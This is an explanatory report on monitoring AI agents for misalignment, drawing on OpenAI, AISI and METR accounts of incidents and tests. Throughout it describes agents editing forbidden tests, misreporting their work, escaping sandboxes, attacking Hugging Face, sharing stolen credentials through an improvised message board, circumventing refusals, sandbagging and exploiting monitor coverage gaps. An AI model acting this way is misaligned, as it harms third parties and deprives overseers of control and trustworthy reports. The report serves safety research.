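# Monitoring AI agents for risky actions and misalignment in training, evaluation and deployment

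## Agents, their records and the systems that watch them

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. It can run code, open files, use accounts and send data. Agent monitoring means that another system, usually a second AI model, reads the record of what the agent does and flags harmful or unauthorised behaviour. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, explains that agents need measures of their own because, unlike earlier generative models, they can act directly on the systems they connect to. An agent may have deleted a database before anyone reads its answer, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person uses it.

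OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, partly to extend monitoring to more of its runs, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Agents in an internal test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early evidence also suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at cyberattacks to cross the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

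### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a harness, which is software that gives the model instructions, tools and permissions, and carries out what the model requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model processes the prompt and returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to act outside the model, such as running a command. The harness carries out any tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model returns a final message. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

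An agent's closing message is a poor guide to what happened during the run. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main product is often the code it has written or changed on the user's machine. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may tell the customer that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses transcript, trace and trajectory for the complete record of a run, including the outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. The reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in text before it acts or answers, is called the chain of thought.

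A trajectory can be longer than the text a model can process at once. When a Codex session grows past a set length, the harness replaces the history with a shorter substitute, so anyone who wants to judge the whole run has to store the earlier steps elsewhere. Some of the model's reasoning may also be unavailable. In Bolin's example, the harness receives a readable summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt, so a customer that monitors its own agents can probably see less of the reasoning than OpenAI can.

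### A run in six steps

Suppose that a developer asks an agent to repair a shop's pricing program. One of the program's tests fails (a test here is a small piece of code that checks whether the program gives an expected answer). The instructions allow the agent to edit the program and forbid it to change the tests. This invented run follows:

| Step | Reasoning | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
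| 1 | Find out what fails. | Run all 38 tests | 37 pass; one expects a price of 12.50 and gets 12.49 |
| 2 | This looks like rounding. | Open the pricing file | The code rounds every price down |
| 3 | Round to the nearest cent instead. | Edit the pricing file | File saved |
| 4 | Check the repair. | Run all 38 tests | The failing test now passes; two others, which expect rounded-down prices, fail |
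| 5 | The tests contradict each other. Changing the expected prices in those two is quickest. | Edit the test file | File saved |
| 6 | Confirm. | Run all 38 tests | All pass |

The agent then reports that it has corrected the rounding and that all 38 tests pass. Both statements are true, but it doesn't mention that it also did what its instructions forbade. The agent would have done better to stop after step 4 and tell the developer that the tests conflict.

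A monitor receives this record as text, along with the agent's instructions and a description of the behaviour to look for. It returns a short verdict, for example that step 5 broke an explicit instruction, that the final report omits the change, that the severity is low and that a person should review the case. How much the monitor can catch depends on how much of the record it receives. The final report alone contains nothing to flag, and the tool call at step 5 alone looks like a routine file edit. The monitor needs the instruction to identify the edit as a violation, and the agent's reasoning to rule out a mistake.

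In the system that OpenAI described in August, activation classifiers run first, checking the model's internal numerical state instead of its text. More thorough monitors, which need more computation, then examine tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) places people at the end of this process, so that they can step in before an incident grows.

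### Why agents act before anyone releases them

Much of an agent's skill comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. For a coding task, the grader may only run the tests. The run above would then earn full marks, and training would strengthen the habit behind step 5 along with the honest debugging. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

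A model learns to use tools by using them, so each training attempt is a run in which the model issues tool calls and a harness carries them out on a working computer. Tests of a model's abilities work the same way. If that computer can reach outside systems, an agent can do harm months before any customer has access to the agent. In September 2026 an OpenAI model reached the live internet from a training run, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

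OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder case in more detail. During an internal evaluation, an agent worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. It had been told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to submit through GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The agent followed the contest's instructions. Its environment blocked access to outside sites, so it spent an hour finding a weakness in the block and then published the results on GitHub. Nobody was harmed. OpenAI soon closed the submission but could not undo the disclosure, because other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

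### What monitoring is easily confused with

In an evaluation, testers choose tasks for a model and grade the results, usually before release, whereas a monitor reads whatever runs occur. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), identifies two weaknesses of evaluations: most take place in controlled settings that lack the variety of real use, and the same input can produce different behaviour on different occasions. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. OpenAI's long-running model, which published the contest entry, showed faults in limited internal use that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI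 paused access and built new evaluations from those faults, so monitoring can provide material for evaluations. Evaluations also need monitoring, because an agent under test can still act through its tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as Sol, one of its 2026 models.

Permission rules apply to single actions before the harness carries them out. OpenAI describes the usual arrangement as blocking actions that the rules disallow and asking the user about sensitive ones. A rule that locked the test file would have prevented step 5 with almost no overhead and more reliably than any monitor. But someone has to think of the rule in advance, and over a long run an agent may reach a forbidden result through steps that the rules permit. In one of OpenAI's cases, a scanner blocked an agent that was trying to use a credential to recover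 other systems' private solutions. The agent worked around the scanner and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so on purpose.

Containment limits what an agent can reach, whether or not anyone reads the record. The standard tool is the sandbox, an isolated computer environment. Even a perfect sandbox around the pricing program would have made no difference in the example, because both files would have been inside it and the agent had a legitimate reason to work there. Sandboxes may also cover less than their users assume. Codex's sandbox applies to the harness's own command tool, and Bolin notes that tools from outside providers must enforce their own limits.

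Commercial performance tracking is also called monitoring, but it has little in common with the monitoring this report covers. Rao and colleagues sort the monitoring of deployed systems into six kinds, and two of them, functionality and operational monitoring, check whether a product works and whether the service stays up. Anthropic likewise uses "production monitoring" to mean tracking metrics and errors in live systems. A dashboard of such metrics would show the pricing run as a success, with six steps and every test passing. Security monitoring, which deals with attacks and misuse, is the closest of the six kinds to this report's subject, and Rao and colleagues list identifying deceptive behaviour among the unsolved challenges. Their definition also covers monitoring only from deployment onward, so it leaves out training and internal testing, where OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face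 and published the contest entry.

### Misalignment, misuse and error

The pricing run contains both an ordinary error and a violation. The error came at step 3, when the agent was trying to do its job but changed the rounding and broke two tests that it had not checked. The violation at step 5 is misalignment, which is behaviour by the model itself that departs from what its users or developer intended or allowed. It would be misuse instead if a dishonest employee told the agent to add a line that diverts a cent from every sale to his own account, and the agent complied. The agent would then be doing what its user asked, and the harm would originate with the user.

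OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applies the distinction to a model with advanced hacking skills. A malicious user could direct the model to attack someone, or the model could take unauthorised action without one. The second can happen inside the company as well as after release. The International AI Safety Report instead distinguishes malicious use from malfunctions. It counts both unreliable performance and loss of control as malfunctions, so error and misalignment fall into the same category.

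The response to an alert depends on its cause. Misuse is a reason to act against an account, and an error is a reason to fix a bug. Misalignment is a reason to examine how the developer trained the model, because it may recur in every other run of that model.

Real records are not always so easy to classify. The agent that published the contest entry had two conflicting instructions, so choosing the wrong one could pass for a mistake. An hour spent looking for a way out of the sandbox is much harder to explain as a mistake. In an Anthropic test about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy it had to follow. It failed the test as written. Anthropic judged its solution better for the user, but an airline might see it as a breach of its rules. Someone has to specify whose intentions count before a monitor can classify such a run.

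### Monitoring, alignment and security

OpenAI's August announcement named three safeguards. Monitoring detects concerning behaviour so that people can respond to it. Alignment makes such behaviour less likely by training and testing a model to behave as intended and stay responsive to human oversight. Security measures limit what a model can access or affect. For example, right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

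Each safeguard helps when another fails. If alignment fails and a model attempts something it should not, the sandbox limits how far the attempt gets and the monitor alerts someone. OpenAI describes rapid detection and containment as "a second layer of defense". If the sandbox has a hole, a well-aligned model does not use it. When OpenAI's earlier models ran into a sandbox limit, they would stop and return to the user.

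In the September incident, the model exploited a fault in its isolation, which left monitoring as the only remaining protection. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going, Business Today reports. If monitoring fails or was never switched on, the developer can rely only on the model's conduct and the isolation, and may learn of a failure only from the damage. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training and other runs with tools.

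Responding to an alert takes time, so monitoring also depends on restricted access and the ability to interrupt an agent. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, the teams on call then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. Even when everyone meets these targets, an agent could keep running for about an hour after the concern is flagged. It can copy a great deal of data in that time if no network control slows it down. The Singapore Consensus treats restricted access, assurance while an agent runs and the ability to interrupt it as separate principles, and a developer could easily have one without the others.

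By November OpenAI's list had grown to four layers. *Managing frontier AI risk* names alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. It emphasizes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment once outside customers have access. These layers are less independent than they appear. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, and its monitors are already largely AI models. If those models share a flaw with the agents they guard against, one alignment failure could weaken both monitoring and security.

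## What counts as a risky action or a sign of misalignment

A monitor needs a description that names the behaviour its developer is worried about. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI listed what its monitors look for: deception, cheating, reward hacking, data exfiltration, circumvention of security or safeguards, sabotage and destructive behaviour. The list doesn't define these terms, but cases in the same report and in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with Astra in September, make it fairly clear what each one covers.

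### The behaviours on the list, and two more

Deception means giving a user, a supervisor or an automatic grader a false picture of the work, for example by claiming to have run tests that were never run. In one evaluation, OpenAI sets a task that normally needs a web search, removes the search tool and checks whether the model admits in its final message that it had no such tool. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as its successor, Astra. OpenAI takes even small falsehoods seriously because an agent that misrepresents its work is harder to supervise. Such falsehoods may also show that the model puts finishing the task ahead of safety.

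Cheating and reward hacking overlap so much that OpenAI uses both terms for the same conduct. During training, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, though it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. The agent found a way to read the hidden copy, pasted it into its submission and earned the reward. Most of the cheating OpenAI found was less inventive, with agents looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

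Data exfiltration means moving data somewhere it isn't supposed to go. An agent that uploads a company's source code to an unapproved file-sharing site has exfiltrated it, even if the agent chose the site only as a convenient place to store the code.

An agent circumvents a safeguard when it finds a way around a control. Codex has a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands before they run and blocks unsafe ones. OpenAI tested how agents respond to a refusal. With the longest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same command, and Astra never did. When the barrier was part of the working environment, such as an "access denied" error, Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, although most of these situations had low stakes. Part of the gap between the two tests is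 probably because a reviewer's refusal is clearer. It comes with an instruction not to try similar actions, whereas an employee might reasonably wonder whether an error message reflects a rule or a fault.

Sabotage is deliberate damage to a piece of work, usually by an agent that appears to be doing the work properly. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol did so in 36 of 100. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, also counts as sabotage. OpenAI warns that it is difficult to distinguish sandbagging from a real lack of skill by looking at the model's actions alone.

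Destructive behaviour covers deleting or breaking more than the task requires, such as wiping files from cloud storage without asking the user. An agent with no bad intent can do as much damage as a saboteur, for example by deleting too much when it clears disk space.

The list does not name two behaviours that mattered a great deal in the Hugging Face incident. One is unauthorised access, which means entering an account, system or data store without permission, for example by logging in with a password that the agent came across. An agent can do this without circumventing any control. OpenAI later found that in May 2026 an agent looking for a missing file had used a Hugging Face access token that the token's owner had accidentally exposed online. Because the token was valid, the agent did not have to defeat any control, and a monitor that looked only for circumvention might have missed it.

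Unauthorised communication between agents means passing information through a channel that nobody provided for that purpose. In May, another agent could not get a file it needed, so it left a note in a shared store of software packages: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI trains its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool, so communication is not a fault in itself, and OpenAI believes the improvised notes grew out of that training. OpenAI reviewed one training run afterwards and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that other agents should not have had, had risen sharply. Unauthorised coordination between agents is among the triggers in a separate escalation framework that OpenAI was drafting in August.

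By September OpenAI's monitor tracked 11 categories, up from six. The categories still overlap. If an agent uses someone else's password to copy a private answer file and then claims to have solved the task honestly, that single run involves unauthorised access, exfiltration, reward hacking and deception.

### Harm, permission and intent

How worrying an agent's action is depends on whether it could do harm, whether someone with the authority to permit it did so, and what the agent was trying to do. A label alone doesn't settle this. An action is often worrying by one of these criteria but not by another, as the following five cases show. The fourth case is invented and the others are real.

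| Case | Could it do harm? | Did anyone permit it? | What was the agent trying to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves a note in a shared store asking for a file | Hardly, taken alone | No | Finish its task |
| An agent attacks the practice network named in its test | Not there, though the same skills could elsewhere | Yes | Pass the test as intended |
| A user wants unreviewed code released at once, and the agent rewrites the check that blocks it | Yes, a fault could reach a live service | The user asked for the release, but nobody approved the change to the check | Do what the user asked |
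| An agent copies an old repair from the version history | No | That depends on the task | Finish quickly |
| An agent that has been told it is in a simulation attacks a real company | Yes | No | Perhaps attack a fictional target |

The note in the first row did no damage, and a monitor that scored only harm would have ignored it. Other agents then found such notes and added their own, and over the following weeks the notes became a message board. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the responders traced it to agents using the store this way but advised that there was no need to stop the test. An assessment of the damage at that point might have supported their advice, but the agents had plainly gone beyond what anyone had allowed. In July, agents used a successor to the message board to share stolen credentials.

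OpenAI's examples of serious flags against Astra include a similar case. A user asked Astra to find out why a system was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. The messages may well have helped with the debugging, and OpenAI mentions no damage, but the user had not given Astra permission to use the service's identity for the investigation.

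The release in the third row also comes from OpenAI's examples. The company's safeguard allowed releases only from the main, reviewed version of the code. Astra edited the release script to make an exception, then attempted the release. It was following the user's request, but asking for an outcome does not automatically approve every means of reaching it. The user may also have had no right to waive the safeguard, since such checks exist partly to restrain employees who are in a hurry. A monitor that judges actions only by the user's wishes would miss this case and all misuse.

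Shortcuts are harder to judge. Suppose an agent is asked to repair a bug and finds in the version history that someone fixed the same bug two years ago. Reusing that fix is good engineering in ordinary work, but it is cheating in a test of whether a model can repair bugs unaided. OpenAI acknowledges that finding hidden efficiencies can be what people want from an intelligent agent, which makes it difficult to separate useful shortcuts from cheating during training. A monitor needs information about the purpose of the task, which many task descriptions leave out.

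Evidence about intent comes mainly from the chain of thought. OpenAI used Astra's reasoning to decide whether its behaviour in coding work was misaligned. It attributes most of the misalignment to the model being eager to finish the task and assuming that it may do anything nobody has clearly prohibited. Such an agent may harm or mislead people without wanting to. AISI drew a similar conclusion after agents in one of its tests tried to deceive real people in July 2026. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, AISI called the deception a by-product of pursuing the task, since nobody had instructed the agent to deceive. Near-impossible tasks probably encouraged the behaviour but did not fully explain it, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

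The last row of the table shows why a monitor can't rely much on an agent's stated intent. In four incidents during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude was connected to the internet although its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access. An agent that believed this would have thought it was attacking a fictional company. But when a model says in its reasoning that its environment is simulated, that is weak evidence of what it would do if it knew the environment was real. OpenAI notes that in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before acting out of scope. A monitor that dropped an alert whenever the agent's reasoning mentioned a simulation could therefore miss a real attack.

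### What changes when the scope is stated

It can be hard to tell whether an agent had permission for an action, because real instructions have gaps. In AISI's July tests, the agents had to break into three connected practice networks and retrieve a "flag", a piece of text that proves success. They also had live internet access so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI, whose model Sol took part, the prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not. AISI meant them to attack only the practice networks, but the legal news service Out-Law reports that AISI had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do on the internet. AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the intended boundary, two involving Sol and 17 involving another developer's models.

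The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber safeguards went after real targets. His criticism of the test set-up is fair, but it doesn't show whether the agents had misunderstood their limits or would have ignored clearer ones.

AISI's later tests of Astra help to distinguish between these explanations. AISI simulated a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models generated the results of every tool call, so Astra could not affect real systems. AISI tested whether Astra would turn to a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people install. When the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI reworded them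 to rule out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%), OpenAI reports.

Changing the wording removed about 97% of the violations, which suggests that Astra was mostly exploiting a gap in its instructions. It had not simply overlooked the scope of the exercise, because in a subset of runs that were more likely to produce violations, it considered the scope in its reasoning every time and often went beyond it anyway. Two violations remained after the change, so a developer that runs an agent many thousands of times would still see it break a clearly stated limit. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, Astra justified some of its attacks by saying they were not dangerous or not forbidden, so it was treating the absence of harm or of a ban as permission.

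Astra tried to get the user's permission before acting in 81% of cases, while Sol and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that the automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement. A person who heard that from a manager might well take it as consent, so the reply was a poor test of whether Astra would respect a refusal. In some runs, however, Astra wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated and still treated it as approval.

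Help Net Security also reports that, in the account AISI published in late September, Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Nothing published explains why 29.2% is higher than the 12% in OpenAI's system card, so the effect of the clearer wording is best judged from the figures of 60 and 2, which OpenAI reports side by side.

OpenAI's own test found the reverse of AISI's ranking of the models. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the cyber test that its agents were working on when they attacked Hugging Face, and planted a second flag in the systems around each problem. An agent could earn this flag dishonestly by attacking those systems. With the longest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. Taken alone, the result would suggest that Astra had learned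 to respect unstated limits.

The results may differ partly because of skill, since AISI's figures count completed attacks and a weaker model may try and fail. Skill is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because AISI also found that Astra conducted unsanctioned attack activity more often than Sol. The tests also cover different boundaries. OpenAI planted its bait in the test's own infrastructure, while AISI simulated software belonging to third parties. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on this bait, although its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks. A model could learn from that training to leave test systems alone without learning to leave other people's systems alone. Respecting one boundary is therefore weak evidence that a model will respect another, and a monitor needs to cover even the boundaries that a model has respected in tests.

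AISI regards Astra's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its results. Astra's reasoning frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies. If Astra attacked only when it was confident that no real person was involved, the attack rates would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. AISI has since tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but that test measured whether the model could break into a well-defended simulated network, not whether it would stay within a stated scope (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

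Telling models when to ask for approval can also change their behaviour, although the benefit varies. OpenAI tested models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, with and without a policy that specified when to stop and get the user's approval. With the policy, Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. Astra's rate of data exfiltration barely changed, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

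### Five months of OpenAI's own coding agents

Most of these figures come from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. In March 2026 OpenAI published an account of what its monitor had found in ordinary work by its employees' coding agents. These agents were a sensitive group because some could read the code and documents behind the company's safeguards and might try to alter them. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most capable model, and could see each full trajectory, including the reasoning. It assigned the behaviour a category and a severity level within 30 minutes of the end of a session, and passed suspicious cases to people for review (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*).

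In its first five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories. It did not cover less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from unusual or local set-ups. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden plan of its own. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. Many of these came from red-teaming, in which employees provoke bad behaviour to test the defences. Tarre does not give the exact share, so the number of moderate alerts from real work could be far below 1,000. Even all 1,000 would be at most about one in 10,000 trajectories. Tarre gives no counts for the lower severity levels.

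The monitor mostly found excessive persistence. One agent tried several ways around an "Access is denied" error, including disguising suspicious content, before it settled on an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI discovered that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this. After it rewrote them, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. Other agents called additional copies of a model to get past restrictions or tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI found no sabotage, sandbagging or scheming in real use, and no sign that an agent was trying to preserve itself.

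Six months later, OpenAI's system card for Astra explained the severity scale more clearly. By then, the scale ran from 0 to 4. Low-severity flags cover things such as overstating confidence or claiming too much success. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without approval. At level 4, the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI says level 4 flags have only been false alarms or come from artificial cases made to test the monitor.

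OpenAI used the scale to compare Astra with Sol. It had each model produce a new final turn for 54,218 past coding tasks by its employees, with simulated tool results. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). At levels 1 and 2, the monitor flagged Astra on 13.62% of tasks and Sol on 19.46%. Astra's misaligned behaviour is therefore either very rare or present in roughly one task in seven, depending on the threshold. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of runs, against 2.8% for Sol, and this suspicion could have improved its behaviour. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model mentioned a possible test, Astra still received about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol.

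The serious flags in September are not good evidence that the agents had become worse, even though they look much more common than the moderate alerts in March. The models were different, OpenAI had added categories, and a "moderate" alert in March may not correspond to level 3 on the later scale.

### Objections to the March figures

OpenAI compared its monitor's flags with its employees' reports. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported as suspicious, along with others that nobody had reported. Critics replied that this was a weak test, because employees report what they happen to notice, and an agent that tried to hide its actions might escape both the employees and the monitor. One of the researchers behind the system answered that a model would first have to think of such an attack, and that the monitor would probably catch the planning because models' reasoning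 was easy to read at the time and seemed difficult for them to control. He added that testing the monitor against deliberate evasion was a high priority.

The answer was reasonable in March, but it depended on readable reasoning. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol and was less likely to reveal its own misbehaviour there. OpenAI had also conceded in March that it could not confidently measure how much misbehaviour its monitor missed in real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly on a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but Tarre notes that OpenAI considered that test easier than real use in several respects.

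Critics also questioned OpenAI's statement that it had seen no evidence of any motivation beyond the original task. One of its own examples was hard to reconcile with this. After an automated script had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, the agent began to write text that looked like commands for the other side to carry out, including one to delete security keys. OpenAI thought this was closer to extreme confusion than to a serious attempt at manipulation, while some readers thought the agent was trying to make the requests stop. The researcher accepted that the original wording could have been better and said that the agents' goals seemed short-sighted, not extending past the current session. The record supports either reading, and a monitor would have to flag the incident without knowing which is right.

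The most basic objection was to using GPT-5.4 Thinking as the monitor. If OpenAI's latest model were scheming, it might not report another copy of itself. The researcher agreed that collusion was a concern and that OpenAI needed to measure it. He still preferred the most capable models as monitors, and said that several models, including older ones, checked every trajectory. He added that the main fault OpenAI had observed was an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to. A monitor with that fault has no obvious reason to protect another agent, because its task is to find misbehaviour. This is a good answer for the misalignment OpenAI had seen by then, but a much weaker one for scheming, which was what worried the critics.

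## What makes monitoring universal, and what happens where it has gaps

A monitor can only catch misbehaviour in the runs it reads. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its monitor read more than 99.9% of the traffic from its employees' coding agents, but this figure covered only coding work. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test that none of the company's chain-of-thought monitors was reading.

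### What a coverage figure counts

Coverage is the fraction of runs in a stated class that a monitor reads. The figure means little unless the developer specifies which models, workloads (training, evaluation, employees' own use, customers' use) and tools the class includes, and how much of each record the monitor receives. Monitoring is universal when the monitor reads every tool-using run in the class, with no sampling and no exempt workloads. A developer can therefore monitor a small class universally while leaving most of its agents unmonitored.

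OpenAI's reported monitoring coverage seems to depend heavily on how coverage is defined. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes coverage before July as "a significant majority" of internal coding-agent use, which sounds like much less than the 99.9% implied in March. One figure may refer to sessions that pass through the company's main system and the other to all use, but outsiders can't tell without the denominators.

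If a developer runs 20 million agent sessions and its monitor reads 99.9% of them, 20,000 go unread. These are unlikely to be a random sample, which would contain only about 0.1% of the violations and so matter little. Most of the traffic that OpenAI's monitor missed in March came from unusual or local set-ups, and an employee with an unusual set-up may well have unusual permissions too.

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the monitored runs contains a serious violation, but one in 100 of the unread runs does. The monitored runs then contain 1,998 violations and the unread runs contain 200, so about one violation in eleven is in a run that nobody reads. More generally, if *u* is the unread share of all runs, and an unread run is *k* times as likely to contain a violation as a monitored one, the share of violations that go unread is

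*ku* / (*ku* + 1 − *u*)

With *u* at 0.001, a *k* of 100 gives 9% and a *k* of 1,000 gives 50%.

These values of *k* are invented, but risk can be very unevenly spread in practice. ExploitGym, the test that the agents were taking in July, has 898 tasks. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them (22%). These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. A developer that monitored every task except these could have reported 78% coverage while missing most of the trouble.

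A count of runs also gives a short run the same weight as a very long one, so a developer could leave its few longest runs unread and barely change its coverage figure. Yet OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when allowed to reason for longer.

The record a monitor reads has to be complete. Some agents on ExploitGym tried to erase or falsify their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the automatic grader. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors receive. If one had succeeded, the monitor could have read every run and still missed the cheating.

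### The test that ran without a monitor

In early July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of comparable scale on ExploitGym. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for collaboration between agents, and never intended to release it. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. To install tools, the agents needed access to a shared store of software packages, and the store could download packages from the internet.

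From 8 July, agents used the store to exchange messages and get online. They then searched other companies' systems for anything that might help with the test. By 13 July they had run code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's live dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected.

Two outside organisations investigated the agents' behaviour: METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that may be untrustworthy. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked and were less interested in stealing answers.

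OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, but its account helps explain METR's conclusion. Most agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They had read online that the scorer also checked how an agent found the flag, so many kept attacking Hugging Face to try to pass that second check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores. A developer that watched only the test results would have seen no sign of the attack.

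OpenAI was already using monitors that read agents' reasoning in many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. The evaluations also lacked the protections that customers' agents normally have, including standing instructions to stay within bounds, classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, and Auto-review. The evaluation cluster did have ordinary security monitoring, which checks for suspicious network traffic and account activity but doesn't read a model's reasoning.

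OpenAI had a good reason to leave out the classifiers, because they would have blocked the attacks that the test was meant to measure. A monitor that only reads and raises alerts would not have interfered with the measurement. OpenAI explains that it prioritized monitoring internal use of frontier models and frontier training runs. It considered these the riskiest workloads because they can combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. An evaluation inside a sandbox presumably looked safer because the sandbox was meant to limit that access. As a result, OpenAI had no monitor on an evaluation whose safety depended heavily on the sandbox.

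Agents in a hacking exercise routinely write about exploits and passwords, so a monitor for the test would have needed to know which targets were in scope to tell a violation from ordinary work. OpenAI's later checks suggest that this problem was manageable. In preliminary experiments on a set of records from the incident, OpenAI found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

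OpenAI also built a new test of how readily a model attacks out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym. With the instructions and harness that its products use, the rate "can drop over 100x". A page of instructions costs far less than a monitor and might have prevented more harm. But OpenAI built this test after the incident, and "can drop" describes a favourable case, so the typical benefit is unclear.

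Even light sampling would have been better than exempting the evaluation altogether. If a monitor had read one run in 100, chosen at random, and each of the 700 attacking agents counted as one run, the chance of reading at least one of them would have been 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. With only ten agents involved, as there might have been in the first hours, the chance would have been about 10%. Sampling can therefore find widespread misbehaviour, though perhaps late, but it will usually miss an isolated case.

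### What people and tools noticed

The agents left many traces that were visible without a chain-of-thought monitor. On 8 May, an agent in an OpenAI training run received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it linked to files the agent could not open from its sandbox. The agent tried to get online through the package store and failed. Four days later, another agent left the first note in the store. By 26 May, agents had used the store to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access.

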